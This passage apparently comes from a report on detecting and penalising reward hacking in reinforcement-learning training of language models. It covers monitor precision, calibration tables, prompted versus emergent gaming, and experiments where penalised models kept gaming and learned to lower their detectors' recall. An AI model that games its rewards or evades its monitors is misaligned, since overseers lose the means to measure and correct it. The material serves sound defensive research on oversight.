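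In Kezendirane's experiments, a monitor's precision fell sharply when exploit attempts became rarer. In the earlier test, the agent attempted exploits in 14 of 60 episodes, and 13 of the small monitor's 37 flags were correct under the narrow prompt. After he changed the agent and adjusted the task, attempts fell to 4 in 288 episodes. The same monitor with the same instructions flagged a smaller share of honest episodes than before (116 of 275), but at most about 3% of its flags were correct.

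The number of flags is the easiest thing to watch. If episodes were independent, chance would rarely move the weekly total of 5,850 by more than about 220. But many episodes are attempts at the same task, which makes the real variation larger, so the laboratory should base its alarm level on the variation in past weeks. It should also count flags separately for each kind of task, because a rise in one can hide a fall in another.

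A jump in flags could mean more gaming or more false positives, and reading a few of them usually shows which. If the total rises to 13,400 because of the upward shift in scores described above, about 4 of 50 randomly chosen flagged episodes would be gamed. If it rises because gaming has increased and the detector is unchanged, about 33 would be. A fall in flags is harder to interpret because the evidence may be among the unflagged episodes, so it requires an audit and a test with known cases of gaming.

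The next table gives the checks that each kind of change requires.

| Change | Probe | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the watched model | Rescore stored episodes and reset the threshold, then check it on new ones | Check the threshold on new episodes |
| New version or new instructions for the text monitor | None | Rescore stored episodes and reset the threshold |
| New tasks or a different mix | Calibrate on honest episodes from the new tasks | Calibrate on honest episodes from the new tasks |

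A company that uses another provider's text monitor should keep to one exact version, since an unannounced update could change every score. During reinforcement learning, the monitored model itself changes constantly. Rescoring a stored set of examples at every checkpoint takes only machine time and would show when the scores begin to drift.

### Gaming that emerges during training

Reinforcement learning can also produce gaming unlike the examples a detector learned from. The easiest way to collect examples is to tell a model to cheat. But according to Kezendirane, *Do Prompt-Elicited Trajectories Reflect Training-Time Reward Hacking?*, a 2026 study of code generation, found that monitors trained on such examples often fail on gaming that arises during training.

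Wong and colleagues found similar results. Their medical probe, which had a recall of only 18% in the earlier comparison, was trained on sycophancy that they produced by prompting. Their biography probe, trained on a public dataset of hallucinations, had a recall of 68% beforehand but only about 30% on the gaming that emerged as the model trained. Kezendirane kept prompted and unprompted episodes separate for this reason, and a calibration set should also separate them.

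### Training runs with a penalty for flagged answers

Wong and colleagues then used their detectors to influence training. They trained Qwen3-4B in the programming, medical and biography environments, ten times per set-up, each time with a different random seed. The detectors' thresholds were meant to give an FPR of 5%. In the basic set-up for programming, a flagged answer lost 3 points, as much as a correct solution earned. They counted a run as gaming if gamed answers outnumbered correct ones, or if the model almost stopped giving correct answers.

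Most of the penalised programming runs still ended in gaming. For comparison, the researchers simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. A simulated detector with 70% accuracy did at least as well as the real ones, although the probe had been 76% accurate before training and the text monitor 86%.

They explain the effect of the simulated detectors by comparing the rewards for gaming and for honest work. A gamed answer earns the full 3.5 points, but a detector with 90% accuracy flags it nine times out of ten, so the expected reward is

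$$3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$$

An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling and solves the problem about 35% of the time, but the detector wrongly penalises one attempt in ten:

$$0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

Honest work therefore pays better. For a detector with recall $r$ and FPR $f$, and a model that solves a share $s$ of the problems, the same calculation says that honest work pays better when

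$$r - f > 1 - s$$

With $s$ at 35%, the difference between recall and FPR must exceed 0.65. It is 0.80 for the simulated detector with 90% accuracy, but before training it was only 0.64 for the real text monitor and 0.41 for the probe. Gaming therefore still earned slightly more reward than not gaming under the text monitor, and much more under the probe, even if neither detector lost any accuracy during training. This was not apparent from the text monitor's 86% accuracy, which came largely from recognising honest answers.

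However, the simulated detector with 70% accuracy did at least as well as both real detectors, even though its difference is only 0.40. Expected reward at the start of training can't explain that result. Wong and colleagues attribute it to the randomness of the simulated errors, which left the model no pattern to learn. Training against a real detector can lower the detector's accuracy.

Testing a text monitor before training may predict little about the results of training with it. Qwen3-235B and GLM 5.1 had almost the same accuracy, recall and false positive rate before training, but the model trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4% of the problems, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with Qwen3-235B. In general, more capable monitors lost less accuracy, though the researchers tested only four.

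Whether training ends in gaming depends on the difficulty of the problems as well as the detector. Without monitoring, all ten runs on the hard problems ended in gaming, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. This fits the formula, because a model that solves more problems has less to gain from gaming.

### Better results with other designs

A probe trained on gamed answers from three earlier programming runs worked much better than the deception probe. It prevented all gaming when Wong and colleagues repeated those runs with the same seeds. It also suppressed gaming with new seeds, though its scores became less reliable in the new runs. In their earlier post, *Steering RL Training*, a penalty based on a probe trained on examples of the same exploit left no gaming in three runs. That probe was 80% accurate during training. A simulated detector with 90% accuracy left gaming in one of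 three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the two detectors, and the later study used ten seeds and twice as many training steps.

For the medical and biography environments, the researchers lowered the thresholds to increase recall and replaced the hardest problems with easier ones. They also used a stronger text monitor. When they used probes, they dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. The next table shows the change in the gaming rate compared with unmonitored training.

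| Environment | Detector | Basic penalty | After the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical answers | Text monitor | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies | Text monitor | No reduction | −86.2 points |

In the medical environment, both detectors reduced gaming to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The biography probe's failure is unsurprising, since it missed so much of the new gaming.

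Stronger penalties generally reduced gaming, but they also gave the detector more influence over what the model learned. In the harshest set-up, 40% of runs collapsed and produced only incorrect answers. Dropping flagged answers is gentler but doesn't directly discourage gaming. In the earlier post, some gaming (0.9%) developed even when a perfect detector removed every gamed answer, whereas a penalty from the same detector kept gaming at about zero.

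### Training with a detector or keeping it for measurement

The argument for training with a detector is that rewarded gaming spreads. If a laboratory only counts gamed episodes, the model keeps learning from them. Penalizing flagged episodes can work before anyone has found and fixed the flaw in the task. The penalty also applies to every flagged episode, while reviewers can read only a small share of them.

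A laboratory that trains a model against its detector may lose its means of telling whether the training worked. Suppose the weekly number of flags falls from 5,850 to 5,085 after a penalty is introduced. Gaming may have become ten times rarer, or it may be as common as before and the detector's recall may have fallen from 90% to 13.5%. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that their detector's recall fell in this way when they penalised a model's reasoning.

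Keeping a second detector out of training helps, but less than one might expect. In three runs that Wong and colleagues trained with Qwen3-235B as the monitor, its accuracy dropped by 43%, while the accuracy of three other text monitors not used in training dropped by 30% to 34%. These estimates are very uncertain, but the monitors probably shared some weaknesses. The detector used for measurement should therefore rely on different evidence from the one used in training, such as hidden tests or the scoring record, and people should still audit random episodes.

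Developers also need to keep the measuring detector out of less obvious decisions, such as which checkpoint to release or which penalty setting to keep. Using it for these choices favours models that score well on it, whether or not they game less. This is weaker pressure than a penalty on every answer, but over many choices it can have the same effect.

When a flag reveals a flaw in a task, repairing the task is usually better than penalising the model, because the repair removes the reward for that exploit without training the model to evade the detector. Penalties make more sense when no repair is available, as with a medical grader that favours agreement with the patient. The laboratory should then treat the training detector's flag count only as a record of penalties applied, and estimate the remaining gaming from the audits.
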